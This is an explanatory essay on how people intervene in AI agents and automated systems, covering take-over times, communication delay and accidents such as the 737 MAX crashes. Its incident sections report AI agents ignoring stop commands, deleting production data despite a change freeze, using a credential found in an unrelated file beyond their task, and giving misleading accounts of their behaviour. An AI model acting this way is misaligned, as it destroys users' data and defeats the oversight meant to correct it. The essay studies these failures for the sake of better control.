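# Human intervention in the behaviour of AI agents, and what control remains when people cannot step in

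## What does it mean for a person to intervene in what an AI agent does?

An AI agent is a system that chooses and carries out a series of actions towards a goal without a person directing each step. Some agents consist only of software, and write code, sort email or buy things with their user's credit card. Others steer cars, aircraft or weapons. The operator is the person who supervises an agent while it runs, and must have the authority to intervene. *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* (2026), a study of tutors who check a chatbot's answers to students, similarly defines human oversight as supervision by a person who typically has the power to influence the system. In a cockpit the operator is a trained professional, but with software agents it is usually the user. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi point out in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) that this user has to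 get a task done and police the agent at the same time.

Nobody has found a clear line between an agent and an ordinary automatic machine. Firlej and Taeihagh (2020), in *Regulating human control over autonomous systems*, note that a single weapon can fall on both sides of it. Some precision-guided munitions move and trigger by themselves, but a person picks the target. A sentry gun with motion detectors finds its own targets, but its trigger is not autonomous. Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf*, use a more practical measure, which is how much work an agent completes between points of human involvement. The people who deploy the agent set that interval, so a user can have a great deal of control or almost none over the same model doing the same task.

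### Four ways of stepping in

A person can intervene directly in an agent's action by approving it, correcting it, taking it over or stopping it. *Intervenability as a Design Requirement for Autonomy and Oversight within Human-Centered AI* (Herrmann, 2026) illustrates most of these with a car that parks itself. The driver chooses the space and starts the manoeuvre, which amounts to approval. If the car is about to roll onto the soil around a tree, she can correct it by telling it to change direction sooner. She can also take over and park the car herself, which means judging the scene and adjusting the steering or the pedals every 100 to 500 milliseconds. If small children come past, she can stop the car until they have gone.

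Herrmann counts an action as an intervention only if it is temporary and the automatic process resumes afterwards. People hesitate to use an emergency stop because it shuts everything down and restarting may be slow and awkward. With a permanent off switch, people may forget to turn the system back on. Some lorry drivers do this after turning off their automatic braking near motorway entrances, where cars cutting in trigger it needlessly. Herrmann proposes a button that suspends the automatic braking for a fixed period and signals when the braking is active again.

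The forms also differ in how much thought they require. Pausing a process requires little more than deciding when to let it resume. Changing a threshold or a rule requires predicting what the change will do, including its side effects if several automatic processes depend on one another. Herrmann derived this ranking from a theory of how people plan their actions and did not test it on users. If the ranking is right, an operator with a few seconds may be able to stop a process but not to correct it well.

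People also step in for reasons that have little to do with danger. *Modeling Distinct Human Interaction in Web Agents* (2026) describes users who corrected an agent that had ignored a price limit on shoes, or freed one that was repeating a useless step. Some stopped the agent early because they feared a mistake they could not undo. Others had asked for toothpaste and realised they cared about the brand only when they saw the agent choosing the wrong one. Checking beforehand would not have caught this, because the users could not yet have written the preference down.

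### In the loop, on the loop, out of the loop

Engineers and lawyers usually classify human intervention by the person's position relative to a "loop" of decisions. Suppose someone asks an agent to clear out an inbox.

With a human in the loop, the agent lists the messages it proposes to delete and deletes nothing until the owner approves. With a human on the loop, it starts deleting and shows its progress, and the owner can stop it at any time. With the human out of the loop, it deletes the messages overnight and the owner sees the result in the morning.

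The first two cases differ in what happens if the owner does nothing. In the first the inbox stays full, and in the second it empties. *Constitutive vs. Corrective* (Baum and Laux, 2026) builds its definitions on this difference. A person is in the loop if the process produces no result without them, and on the loop if the process runs by default but they can divert it. Someone whose signature is compulsory is in the loop even if they sign everything unread, so Baum and Laux refuse to treat presence in the loop as proof of oversight. The labels also don't apply to a machine as a whole. In their example, one car waits for the driver's consent before changing lanes (in the loop), picks its own route unless the driver objects (on the loop), and brakes in an emergency faster than any driver could object.

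*Safety, Trust, and Ethics Considerations for Human-AI Teaming in Aerospace Control* (Hobbs and Li, 2023) recommends human approval for separate decisions with long gaps between them, such as planning a trajectory. It recommends on-the-loop supervision where people may decide too slowly and not every action needs consent. It leaves the person out where regular communication is impossible.

The 695 publicly reported failures that Wang and colleagues collected include a real case like the inbox example. A director of AI alignment at Meta watched an agent built on the OpenClaw software start mass-deleting her Gmail messages. She was on the loop and saw the problem, but the agent carried on despite repeated stop commands from her phone. By the time she reached her computer and killed the process, it had permanently deleted more than 200 emails.

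Software agents are moving away from step-by-step approval. Users of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, approve 97% of its requests for permission, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*. Most of those requests probably concern harmless commands, so the figure doesn't prove that users are careless, but it does mean that manual approval blocks very little. Anthropic has since made an automatic mode, in which the agent works for longer without asking, the default on several of its plans, and reports that this mode matched or beat manual review on every measure it tested. Earlier in the year, Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), an analysis of millions of interactions, found that Claude Code was already working alone for longer.

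### Supervisory control and its levels

The idea of overseeing a machine that handles the details itself is much older than software agents. Thomas Sheridan, a mechanical engineer at MIT, called it supervisory control. In his strict definition, reproduced in *Human control of AI systems* (Tsamados, Floridi and Taddeo, 2024), one or more people give a computer subgoals from time to time and receive information back. Meanwhile, the computer runs the inner control loop, in which it repeatedly reads the sensors and adjusts the machinery. The supervisor's five jobs are, in order, to plan the task, program the computer with the plan, monitor, intervene, and learn from what happened. How well the supervisor intervenes depends heavily on how well they monitor.

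*Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (Sheridan and Verplank, 1978), a review of how people control underwater vehicles from a distance, divides the range between manual and automatic work into ten levels. Four are most relevant to intervention.

| Level | How person and computer divide the work | If the person does nothing |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | The computer selects an action and carries it out if the person approves | No action follows |
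| 6 | The computer selects an action and informs the person in plenty of time to stop it | The action goes ahead |
| 7 | The computer does the whole job and then informs the person | The action is already complete |
| 10 | The computer determines whether to do the job, and whether to inform the person at all | The person may never find out |

Baum and Laux place the break between gate and switch at the step from level 5 to level 6, which the scale presents as just another increment. The wording of level 6 has also changed. In 1978 the person had "plenty of time" to stop the action, but a version that Sheridan published with two colleagues in 2000 gives the person "a restricted time to veto". Level 6 can therefore refer to two situations that differ greatly for anyone who has to make the veto.

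The levels became far more influential than Sheridan intended. Defence organisations used them, and car regulators and standards bodies adopted their own. Sheridan later objected that he had never meant his levels as "a prescription for designing automation", according to *Unsafe At Any Level*, an opinion piece in Communications of the ACM by researchers in aviation and military automation. The article complains that the levels for cars describe only what the machine can do. A designer who follows them automates whatever the technology permits and leaves the driver to do the rest, whether or not a person can do it. Tsamados and colleagues add that nobody has given proper guidance on choosing a level for a given setting. The levels are still useful for describing systems, but a system's level is weak evidence that anyone can control it.

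### What the word "loop" hides

Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026), in *Humanwashing*, go further and criticise the idea of the loop itself. Sheridan's diagrams showed a real loop, in which information flowed from sensors to a controller and instructions flowed back to the machinery, with a person as part of the circuit. A system that scores applicants or recommends medical treatment has no such circuit. It takes in information from many places and produces a decision, but nothing routinely returns to those places. "In the loop" also has two meanings. Keeping a friend in the loop means keeping them informed without expecting them to act, whereas a control loop exists to change what happens next. A company can therefore advertise a human in the loop when an employee merely receives the output. Wilson and colleagues call this "humanwashing", after greenwashing.

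Some of the confusion comes from the phrase's origins, which Mitchell and colleagues trace to three fields where the person had different roles. In aviation the person was there to prevent accidents, in weapons policy to authorise force, and in machine learning to give feedback that could improve the model. A user who clicks "approve" on an agent's request may be doing all three without knowing it.

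The complaint about the missing return path applies better to scoring systems than to agents, because an agent that deletes some emails, reads the inbox again and deletes more is running a loop in Sheridan's sense. The complaint about information and control applies to both. Wilson and colleagues would replace the metaphor with plain questions about who is involved and where, what they can see, when they can intervene, and whether their intervention has any effect. Tsamados and colleagues similarly focus on results and ignore the operator's position. They define operational human control as the decisions and actions by which operators keep deployed AI systems effective, meaning that the systems perform well and stay safe, ethical and lawful. By this definition, an operator who approves everything without reading it exercises no operational control. Meaningful human control, a contested standard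 from the debate over autonomous weapons, also concerns whether a person can answer for what the system does.

### The conditions for direct intervention

People can still decide whether to run an AI agent that operators cannot control during operation. John McDermid, a specialist in the safety of autonomous systems, distinguishes these two kinds of control in the University of York's *Human control of AI and autonomy* (2019). A person can intervene and override the system while it operates, and people can judge beforehand whether they understand it well enough to deploy it. Such prior control also covers where an agent may act, for how long and within what limits. It can include an automatic off switch, which halts the agent when it breaches a limit, or a planned minimum-risk state, such as a car stopped at the roadside. McDermid concludes that human control is always possible, though it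 becomes less direct, and that the burden of proving the technology sound grows as people rely on it more.

Firlej and Taeihagh draw a similar distinction, based on American policy on weapons and vehicles, between direct and indirect control. Direct control concerns how far a system depends on a person, for instance whether an operator can override it, while indirect control concerns how far people can trust the system's performance. They quote a United States delegation arguing that an operator who reflexively presses a button to approve each strike exercises "little, if any, judgment", even though the control is as direct as it could be. Baum and Laux draw the boundary differently, counting limits that people set in advance as a form of being on the loop, provided that someone can inspect the results and revise the limits. Setting a limit in advance still does not let a person correct a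 particular decision when it is made.

McDermid gives three conditions for control during operation. The first is that the operator must be able to understand what the system recommends or is about to do while there is still time to choose something else.

The second condition is knowledge, and his standard is demanding. The operator has to know the system's limits, the consequences of the action and the surroundings, since an action that is safe in one place may be dangerous in another. At least some of this knowledge has to come from outside the system. A judge who receives a computer's recommended prison sentence can check it against case law and their own training, but an operator who knows only what the system displays has nothing to check it against and will tend to click "OK" automatically. This condition is hard to meet with software agents. Mitchell and colleagues describe overseers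 facing long streams of an agent's reasoning, plans and commands, produced faster than anyone can properly review, and note that agents sometimes give misleading accounts of their own behaviour.

The third condition is skill, the ability to carry out the intervention well. Skill depends on practice, which automation removes. McDermid expects drivers of highly automated cars to lose skills that were once routine, while new systems require skills that nobody has yet taught them.

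The Gmail incident suggests a fourth condition, which is implicit in McDermid's list. The owner understood what was happening and knew what she wanted, but her commands had no effect. An operator needs a working link, meaning a channel that carries information out and commands back, and that reaches something able to halt the action. Radio contact with a distant vehicle is an obvious example, but a chat window may also fail to provide such a link. Wang and colleagues observe that users who regained control of an agent generally did so from outside the interface they had been using to instruct it, for example from a second device or through an administrator. They counted 42 incidents in which an attempt to stop, override or hand over failed. In 25 of those the user was involved at every step, so close involvement does not guarantee that a user can intervene. Another 60 incidents left no useful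 time to act, and 54 of these involved agents working largely on their own. The counts come from publicly reported failures and do not measure how often such failures happen in ordinary use.

Which of the four conditions fails depends on the setting. Time is the first to fail in automated trading, missile defence and emergency braking, and with software agents that can finish a destructive command in seconds. The communication link is the main problem for spacecraft, underwater vehicles and drones whose radio signals an enemy can jam. Drivers and pilots who seldom steer by hand lose skill. Insufficient knowledge is the usual problem for people who supervise software agents, and for weapons crews whose picture of the sky comes from the same system they are meant to check.

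## When is there enough time for a person to step in?

An operator has enough time when the required time is no longer than the available time. The available time runs from the first sign of a problem to the moment after which nobody can prevent the harm. The required time is how long the person and the link need, between them, to respond to that sign. Written out, the condition is:

*time to notice + understand + decide + send the command + have it take effect ≤ available time*

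Suppose a car is driving itself along a motorway and sounds an alarm because a lorry has stopped ahead. The driver notices the alarm and looks up from her phone. She has to find the lorry, check whether the next lane is free, and decide whether to brake or change lanes. Then she has to get her hands and feet back to the controls and brake or steer. (A remote operator would also have to wait for the signal to travel.) If she brakes, the brakes take time to slow the car. These steps can overlap, which saves time but also means that she may brake before she has worked out what is wrong.

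A person often has less time to step in than it seems. If the car is travelling at 30 metres per second (108 km/h) and the lorry is 210 metres away, they will collide in seven seconds. Hard braking from that speed takes about 56 metres, so the driver must be braking hard within about 5.1 seconds of the alarm. Braking that starts in the remaining 1.9 seconds is too late to stop the car before it hits the lorry. Researchers who study automated driving usually quote the full time until the collision, here seven seconds, and call it the time budget.

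In some failures the operator sees no sign of trouble until the damage is complete, so even a faster operator would have no time to step in.

### Why the average is the wrong number

People's response times vary, so a given amount of time will be enough for only some interventions. Suppose the median time a person needs is 3 seconds and the 95th percentile is about 7. If a designer uses the median and allows 3 seconds, half of all interventions will come too late. Allowing 7 seconds would reduce that to about 5%.

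To estimate the failure rate for other windows, we have to assume how response times are distributed. They usually bunch at the fast end and have a long tail of slow ones, so a lognormal curve, in which the logarithm of the time follows a bell curve, is a reasonable choice. The two percentiles fix its spread at ln(7/3)/1.645, or about 0.515, and the curve then gives the failure rate for any other window.

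| Window | Interventions that come too late |
|---|---|
| 3 seconds | 50% |
| 5 seconds | 16% |
| 7 seconds | 5% |
| 10 seconds | 1% |
| 15 seconds | 0.1% |
| 27 seconds | 0.001% |

Reducing the failure rate from one in twenty to one in a thousand requires a window about twice as long. If the link adds just one second of delay, the failure rate for a 5-second window rises from 16% to 29%.

The bottom rows are less reliable than the top ones because they extend the curve far beyond the data it was fitted to. Zhang, de Winter and colleagues (2019), in *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving*, point out that the risk of a crash depends on extreme cases, such as a driver who has fallen asleep. A curve fitted to alert volunteers does not cover such cases. Zhang and colleagues therefore decline to derive a safe time budget from their averages, although they had more data than anyone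 before them.

### How fast drivers take back control

A meta-analysis pooled 129 experiments, with 4,556 participants in total, on how quickly drivers take back control from an automated car. In a typical experiment, the participant sits in a driving simulator with hands off the wheel and feet off the pedals, often reading or playing a game. An alarm sounds or a hazard appears, and the computer records how long the participant takes to brake, steer or press a button. Many laboratories count a response once the wheel has turned two degrees or the brake pedal has moved a tenth of its travel. The average response time across all conditions was 2.72 seconds, but averages for individual conditions ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds.

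Two of the experiments show why the range is so wide. De Winter and colleagues (2016) told participants to brake when a conspicuous red stop sign appeared, and they took 0.87 seconds on average. Politis and colleagues (2018) gave participants a 60-second countdown, and they took 19.8 seconds on average, with a standard deviation of 9.3 seconds. The second group took longer because the countdown gave them no reason to hurry.

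Other studies also find that drivers take longer to take over when they have more time. Zhang and colleagues report an earlier review in which drivers given 3, 4, 6 and 7 seconds took 1.14, 2.05, 2.69 and 3.04 seconds on average, or about two-fifths to half of the time available. When the same experiment tested both a long and a short deadline, drivers took an average of 1.35 seconds longer under the long one. Drivers with time to spare check their mirrors and adjust their seat before they take the wheel. The time they need therefore depends partly on the time available, so a designer can't measure it under one deadline and assume that it holds under another.

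Some other influences are about as large. Holding a phone or tablet added 1.33 seconds. Drivers responded 1.41 seconds faster to an alarm they could hear or feel than to one they could only see, though few studies tested this. In a related experiment, drivers took longer to move their arms back to the wheel than to perceive and process the alarm, so much of the delay is physical movement.

Drivers were also a second faster the second time they had to take over. In 92 of the 129 studies the same people went through several conditions, so the averages include responses from people who had practised. A driver whose car has driven without a fault for a year will meet her first emergency without that practice. The averages also leave out participants who never reacted. Both facts make the published times look too short. But nearly all the experiments took place in simulators, where nobody can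 get hurt, so some participants may have responded more slowly than they would on a road.

### Reacting and understanding

Take-over time is measured only until the driver touches the controls, so it doesn't show whether she knew what she was doing. In several of the experiments, participants who had little time or a lot on their minds responded quickly but hazardously, braking or steering violently. *Systematic review and meta-analysis of take-over time from automated driving*, which covers 51 studies, found that shorter take-over times were associated with harsher manoeuvres, less steady lane-keeping and moderately more crashes. The quick responses may not have caused those crashes, since the emergencies that force people to respond quickly are also more dangerous. The two meta-analyses disagree about the effect of traffic, which slowed drivers down by about half a second in the first and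 sped them up in the second.

Both sets of results suggest that people need much longer to take over well than to take over at all. Zhang and colleagues summarise two earlier reviews of take-over quality. One judged anything under 7 seconds too short for a fully distracted driver, and the other considered 10 seconds adequate. Those figures are roughly three times the average reaction time.

*Aligning Human-Agent Teamwork Plans With Human Factors in Time-Critical Decision Making* (Neerincx, van der Mijn and Barnhoorn, 2026) describes a mechanism that would explain the gap. In one family of psychological models, people collect evidence until it reaches a threshold and then decide. Time pressure lowers the threshold, so they decide sooner and with less evidence. Their attention also narrows to whatever stands out, and stress makes them more likely to stick with their first choice. Experts suffer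 less from this because their shortcuts are better, at least in situations that resemble their experience. If the models are right, operators often meet tight deadlines by spending less time understanding the situation.

As automation becomes more reliable, failures become rarer, but people can need more time to step in when one occurs. According to the National Academies' *Human-AI Teaming* (2022), the more reliable an automatic system is, the less likely its overseers are to know what is going on when they have to take over.

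### How much time different settings allow

| Setting | Available time | Where the figure comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Armoured vehicle under rocket fire | About 0.5 seconds | Flight time of a grenade covering 150 metres at 300 metres per second |
| Car handing control back to its driver | Often 3 to 7 seconds | The commonest time budgets in take-over experiments |
| Software agent deleting a database | At most 9 seconds once deletion starts | A company's loss of its data in 2026 |
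| Airliner pushing its own nose down | Under 10 seconds | A simulator test for the Boeing 737 MAX |
| Air-defence crew facing an apparent missile | About 1 minute | A Patriot battery in Kuwait in 2003 |
| Nuclear plant at the start of an accident | Often 30 minutes | A design rule |

The figures are not strictly comparable, because experimenters chose the time budget for cars, while engineers build in the period for nuclear plants. They still differ enough to divide the settings into groups.

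No person can react in time to stop the grenade. Its half-second flight is shorter than the fastest average response time in any of the 129 driving studies, and a defence system needs part of that half second to fire. Systems that shoot down incoming rockets therefore work without human approval, and the crew decides whether to switch them on. The National Academies accept that, for the same reason, AI may have to act alone in cybersecurity.

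In the next four settings, a person usually has time to press a control, but it is much less certain that they can press the right one. The best evidence on this comes from accidents.

### One minute in Kuwait

On 22 March 2003 an American Patriot missile destroyed a Royal Air Force Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait from a mission over Iraq, killing the pilot and navigator instantly. The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004), a summary of the British inquiry, explains how this happened.

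The Patriot system classified objects by their flight path and by whether they answered an electronic request to identify themselves. Its criteria for an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar, were broad enough to cover models from all over the world. The Tornado met them as it began its descent. The aircraft's identification equipment had a fault, most likely in the power supply, that its crew did not know about. The aircraft could also have answered with a second, unencrypted set of codes, but the battery did not have them loaded. The battery's crew saw a symbol on the radar screen indicating that a missile was coming straight at them.

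They had about one minute to decide whether to fire. *The Cove*, the Australian Army's professional development site, reports a longer interval of three minutes, from the classification to the Tornado's destruction.

The crew had ample time to react, since a minute is more than twenty times what the average driver needs to grab the wheel, but they lacked a way to use it to find out more. Their communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so they reached their headquarters by radio through a neighbouring battery. The inquiry thought a wider view of the airspace would probably have helped them recognise a friendly aircraft. Their training also discouraged them from checking further, since the army taught Patriot crews to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. Tsamados and colleagues cite a later admission by the US Army that Patriot operators "commonly lose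 situational awareness of air tracks", which suggests this crew was not unusual.

The inquiry also found that if the crew had held fire, the system would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. Waiting would probably have saved the aircraft, whereas in the earlier examples the danger was that a person would act too late. The crew acted within their deadline, but that deadline came from a classification they could not know was wrong. If the classification had been correct, waiting might have killed them. Helping operators respond faster reduces the risk that they approve an action too late, but it does not stop them from approving one too soon.

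### The pilots that Boeing assumed

Boeing fitted the 737 MAX with software called MCAS, which pushed the aircraft's nose down by moving the horizontal stabiliser on the tail. As first delivered, it acted when a single sensor indicated that the nose was too high relative to the airflow. Pilots could reverse the movement with switches on the control wheel, but if the reading stayed high, MCAS moved the stabiliser again five seconds later. To end the cycle, the pilots had to flip two cutout switches on the console between the seats. In October 2018 and March 2019, faulty sensor readings set off MCAS on a Lion Air flight and an Ethiopian Airlines flight. Both aircraft crashed, killing all 346 people on board.

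Before the aircraft entered service, Boeing had to judge how dangerous an unwanted activation would be, which depended on how quickly pilots would respond. The US National Transportation Safety Board reviewed that judgement in *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process*. Consistent with federal guidance, Boeing assumed that pilots would readily recognise the problem, act immediately to relieve the forces on the controls and follow a memorised procedure. Aviation Week's *Boeing Aware Of Pilot-Response Issues During MAX Certification, Report Finds* gives the assumed response time as 4 seconds or less. This assumption helped Boeing classify the failure as "major", which is less severe than "hazardous" or "catastrophic" and carries lighter safety requirements.

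Boeing had evidence against that response time. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure (2020) found that one of the company's own test pilots took more than 10 seconds to diagnose and respond to an activation in a simulator, and described the result as "catastrophic". Boeing did not tell the Federal Aviation Administration, which certified the aircraft.

The simulator tests behind the safety assessment were also easier than the real failure. Boeing's engineers moved the stabiliser as MCAS would, but did not simulate the faulty sensor that could cause this. On the accident flights, the faulty sensor also made the captain's control column shake and set off warnings that the airspeed and altitude displays disagreed. Unlike the simulator pilots, who had one problem to identify, the airline crews had to work out which of several alarms mattered.

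Flight data from the crashes show the difference between reacting and understanding unusually clearly. On the Lion Air flight, the first nose-down movement lasted 10 seconds. The crew countered it and more than 20 others over the next six minutes, until they could no longer keep up with the last few. They reacted roughly as the assumption required, but they never used the cutout switches that would have ended the cycle. On the Ethiopian flight, the first movement lasted 9 seconds, and the captain began to trim the nose back up about 3 seconds after it stopped. That was about 12 seconds after the movement began, three times Boeing's figure. The crew identified the cutout switches and used them, but by then the aircraft was so far out of trim that they had to keep pulling on the controls to stay level. The data show short electric trim inputs half a minute before impact, so the switches were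 probably back on. Five seconds after those inputs, MCAS pushed the nose down again.

Another Lion Air crew had survived the same fault on the same aircraft one flight earlier. After the stabiliser had moved several times, they noticed that the aircraft was trimming itself, cut the power to the stabiliser and flew the rest of the flight by hand. Some pilots could solve the problem, and Boeing's assumption may well have been right about them. Assuming that all pilots would do as well was the same mistake as allowing everyone only the median response time. The NTSB asked for more robust ways to check such assumptions before regulators rely on them.

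### Assuming that nobody acts

Nuclear engineers make a much more pessimistic assumption. When they analyse the accidents that a plant has to withstand, they commonly assume that the operators do nothing for the first few minutes, and often for the first 30. The automatic systems have to keep the reactor safe for that long. Operators may act sooner, but the safety case can't depend on it.

No single minimum time for operator action applies worldwide. The International Atomic Energy Agency's design requirements call for automatic action wherever a response must be prompt and reliable. They allow designers to rely on operators only if there is enough time between detecting a problem and needing to act on it. The relevant US standard, ANSI/ANS-58.8, which the American Nuclear Society revised in 2019, sets criteria for how much time an analysis must allow before it can count on a manual action.

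Under this rule, nuclear designers assume that operators will be slow and build a plant that gives them time to act. Boeing instead decided what the aircraft would do and then assumed that pilots would be fast enough to correct it. Aviation can't simply copy the 30 minutes, because an aircraft with a serious fault may not stay in the air that long. But it could adopt the same burden of proof, accepting a response time only after ordinary crews have achieved it with all the alarms sounding. Even with enough time, operators may not know what to do. At Three Mile Island in 1979, as Tsamados and colleagues note, they could not work out what had caused the failure or how to resolve it.

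### Nine seconds to delete a database

Software agents have no equivalent of the nuclear rule, and the person supervising one is often busy with something else. In July 2025 an agent made by the company Replit deleted data on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies while the user, Jason Lemkin, was testing it. Fortune (2025) reports that a freeze on all changes was in force and that the agent had instructions not to proceed without human approval. Those instructions should have given Lemkin as long as he liked to decide, but the agent could act without his approval, so he had no time to step in.

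The best-documented timings come from PocketOS, a small company whose software runs car rental businesses. Its founder, Jer Crane, describes the incident of 24 April 2026 in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*. A programming agent, Cursor running Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6, was doing a routine task in a test environment when it encountered mismatched login credentials and tried to fix the problem by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company's cloud provider. It used a token (a kind of password for software) that it had found in an unrelated file. Crane had created the token to manage web addresses, but it could also be used to delete anything in the account. The agent deleted the volume with a single command, which Railway's system did not ask it to confirm, and the volume turned out to hold the live database and its backups.

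The deletion took 9 seconds. Crane alerted Railway's chief executive within 10 minutes. That is quick for a person who has to discover a loss, work out its cause and find someone to call, but it was too slow to stop the deletion.

The 9 seconds cover only the deletion. Before that, the agent had decided on a fix and searched for a token, and somebody reading its log then might have noticed the danger. Crane gives no timings for those steps, so a person may have had more than 9 seconds to step in. But that person would have had to read the log continuously and realise that the search for a token was about to lead to a deletion.

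In *How I Dropped Our Production Database*, the blogger alexeyondata describes using Claude Code to move a website in February 2026. The agent used Terraform, a tool that builds and removes cloud infrastructure according to a file recording what exists. Late one evening the blogger saw the agent creating far too many resources, stopped it and asked why. The intervention worked, but the agent had already created some duplicates.

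While cleaning up the duplicates, the agent announced that it would run Terraform's "destroy" command because that would be simpler. This seemed logical to the blogger, who let it go ahead. But the agent had meanwhile replaced the current record with an older one that listed the live infrastructure of a course platform. The command deleted two and a half years of students' work. The blogger had a clear warning and had already shown that stopping the agent was possible, but did not know that the record had changed. No announcement of the command alone could have revealed this. The cloud provider restored the data 24 hours later from a copy that its customer could not see.

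PocketOS also got its data back. Crane first had to restore a three-month-old backup, and he spent the Saturday helping customers reconstruct bookings from payment records and calendars. Railway later recovered the database, according to its own account of the case, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, by Mahmoud Abdelwahab. Abdelwahab disputes part of Crane's criticism. He writes that Railway did offer tokens with narrower powers, but concedes that the process for creating one did not make the right choice obvious.

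Abdelwahab also explains why the deletion was so final. A person who deleted a volume through Railway's website had 48 hours to undo it. A program that sent the same instruction directly to Railway's servers had no such period, even though a person was less likely to be watching, because the company had built that route for scripts that were meant to carry out instructions exactly. Railway's *Undoable volume deletes* (2026) announced a week after the incident that the 48 hours now apply to both routes. Crane's 10 minutes were too long to stop a 9-second deletion, but they would fall well within the new period.

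## What do slow, narrow or broken links do to control?

An operator may have plenty of time, understand the problem and know how to fix it, and still be unable to help because of the link to the agent. Links go wrong in four main ways.

| Fault | What goes wrong | What the operator loses |
|---|---|---|
| Latency | Every message arrives late | The chance to respond to the agent's present state |
| Low bandwidth | The link carries little data per second | Most of the detail needed to choose a command |
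| Intermittent contact | The link closes for minutes or hours | Any influence until it reopens |
| Jamming or false signals | An opponent drowns out messages or sends fake ones | Contact at the worst moment, or any reason to trust what arrives |

The faults often occur together. For example, if a jammer drowns out part of a message, the sender may have to repeat it, so the operator experiences the jamming as a delay.

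### Delay counts twice

Latency delays both the agent's report to its operator and her command in reply. Suppose an underwater vehicle is 7.5 kilometres away and moving at 2 metres per second. Seawater quickly absorbs radio waves, so she communicates with it by sound, which travels through water at about 1,500 metres per second. Each message takes about 5 seconds to arrive, so even if she replies instantly, the vehicle moves about 20 metres between sending its report and receiving her command.

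The vehicle sends a report of its position. By the time the report arrives, the vehicle has moved 10 metres. If the operator replies instantly, it moves another 10 metres before her command reaches it, so the command takes effect 20 metres from the place she was responding to. A real operator also has to think. If that takes 8 seconds, the distance grows to 36 metres:

*distance = speed × (2 × range ÷ signal speed + thinking time) = 2 × (10 + 8) = 36 metres*

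Now suppose the report shows a wreck 30 metres ahead. The vehicle will hit it 15 seconds after sending the report, and the report and the operator's command take 10 of those seconds to travel. The operator therefore has 5 seconds to think, and less once we allow for the vehicle's stopping distance. If she takes 8, the vehicle hits the wreck 3 seconds before her command arrives. Halving the speed to 1 metre per second would give her 20 seconds to think, four times as long, because the vehicle would take 30 seconds to reach the wreck and the messages would still take only 10.

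She also has to wait to learn whether her command worked. The command takes 5 seconds to arrive and the confirmation takes 5 seconds to return, so her screen shows no response for 10 seconds. She may well be tempted to send the command again.

### Move and wait

An operator who keeps correcting a delayed machine can overshoot, because each correction responds to feedback that does not yet show the effect of earlier ones. The same thing can happen with an unfamiliar shower, when someone turns the tap, feels no change, turns it further and is scalded when the hot water arrives.

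Engineers at MIT studied this problem in the 1960s, when they expected people to work in space and under the sea through mechanical arms. *Remote Manipulative Control with Transmission Delay* (Sheridan and Ferrell, 1963) measured how delay affected the time people needed for a simple task. *Remote manipulation with transmission delay* (Ferrell, 1965) then tested simple and complex tasks in which the arm copied the operator's movements after a delay. Most operators spontaneously adopted what Ferrell called a "move-and-wait" strategy, in which they made a movement and waited to see its result before making the next one.

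The strategy worked, and it made the cost of delay predictable. Ferrell could accurately predict how long a task would take under delay from measurements made without any. The time depended on how much people could do "open-loop", meaning without feedback, before they had to stop and look. As an approximation:

*time with delay ≈ time without delay + number of waits × round-trip delay*

A task that takes 20 seconds without delay and requires 8 waits takes 44 seconds with a 3-second delay and about 3 hours and 20 minutes with a 25-minute delay. Delicate steps slow down most because people have to check their work more often. When distance makes the delay unavoidable, the only way to save time is to have fewer waits by letting the machine do more by itself between them, as in Sheridan's supervisory control.

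Moving and waiting is only safe if nothing bad happens during the wait. A mechanical arm can hold still, but a car on a public road keeps rolling, and other road users keep moving even if it stops. Ji, van den Boom and colleagues (2024) describe how delays from the network, the processing of sensor data, the driver's reaction and the vehicle's own machinery add up in remote driving. The network delay varies with location, congestion and weather, so a remote driver can't compensate by always steering a fixed fraction of a second early. To stabilise the vehicle, Ji and colleagues supplement the remote operator with an automatic "act-and-wait" controller, which alternates between correcting and holding off so that the effects of one correction can appear before it makes another.

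How much delay a remote driver can tolerate depends on the car's speed and the room around it. At 50 km/h a car covers about 14 metres per second. If the link and machinery take 0.3 seconds in total, the car travels about 4 metres between the camera capturing a scene and the driver's command taking effect, not counting the driver's reaction time. If there is room for only 1 metre, the delay has to stay below about 0.07 seconds at that speed. At 10 km/h it could be 0.36 seconds, so a limit on delay is of little use without a speed limit.

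### Driving a rover from another planet

Mars is on average 225 million kilometres from Earth, so a radio signal takes about 12.5 minutes to travel between them. Anthropic's *Claude AI Powers NASA's First AI-Planned Mars Rover Drive* puts the delay at about twenty minutes, which is realistic when the planets are far apart. At either distance, as NASA explains, nobody can steer a rover with a joystick. A driver who saw a boulder on the screen would be seeing a scene at least several minutes old.

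Operators therefore use a very slow version of move and wait. For 28 years, human planners have studied images and data from the rover, sketched a route and sent it to Mars as a series of waypoints, fixed locations where the rover takes up a new set of instructions. They usually place the waypoints no more than 100 metres apart to avoid hazards. The rover then carries out the plan, and the planners learn the result afterwards.

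Over the years, engineers have given rovers more to do between waypoints. NASA JPL's *NASA’s Perseverance Sets Off-World Record for Total Distance Driven* (2026) describes how AutoNav, the Perseverance rover's navigation system, photographs the terrain during a drive, builds a three-dimensional map of hazards and plots a course to the next waypoint. Perseverance has used AutoNav for more than 90% of its distance, whereas the earlier rovers Spirit and Opportunity used the first version for about 5% of theirs. Perseverance has driven as far as 412 metres in one Martian day. People still set limits where they know the system is weak. Glare interferes with the navigation cameras, for instance, so a rover driving towards the Sun has to park by mid-afternoon.

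Delay also leaves a rover idle when it finishes a task early, because nobody on Earth can promptly tell it to begin the next one. For its first two and a half years on Mars, Perseverance carried out tasks at times people had fixed in advance. In October 2023 its operators switched to the On Board Planner, software that adjusts the schedule to current conditions and to how long tasks actually take (Chien, Francis and Gaines, *The AI Upgrade Helping Perseverance Work Smarter on Mars*, 2026). The planner has raised the rover's scientific productivity by more than 10%, according to Aerospace America's *First autonomous mission planning system to run on another planet* (2026).

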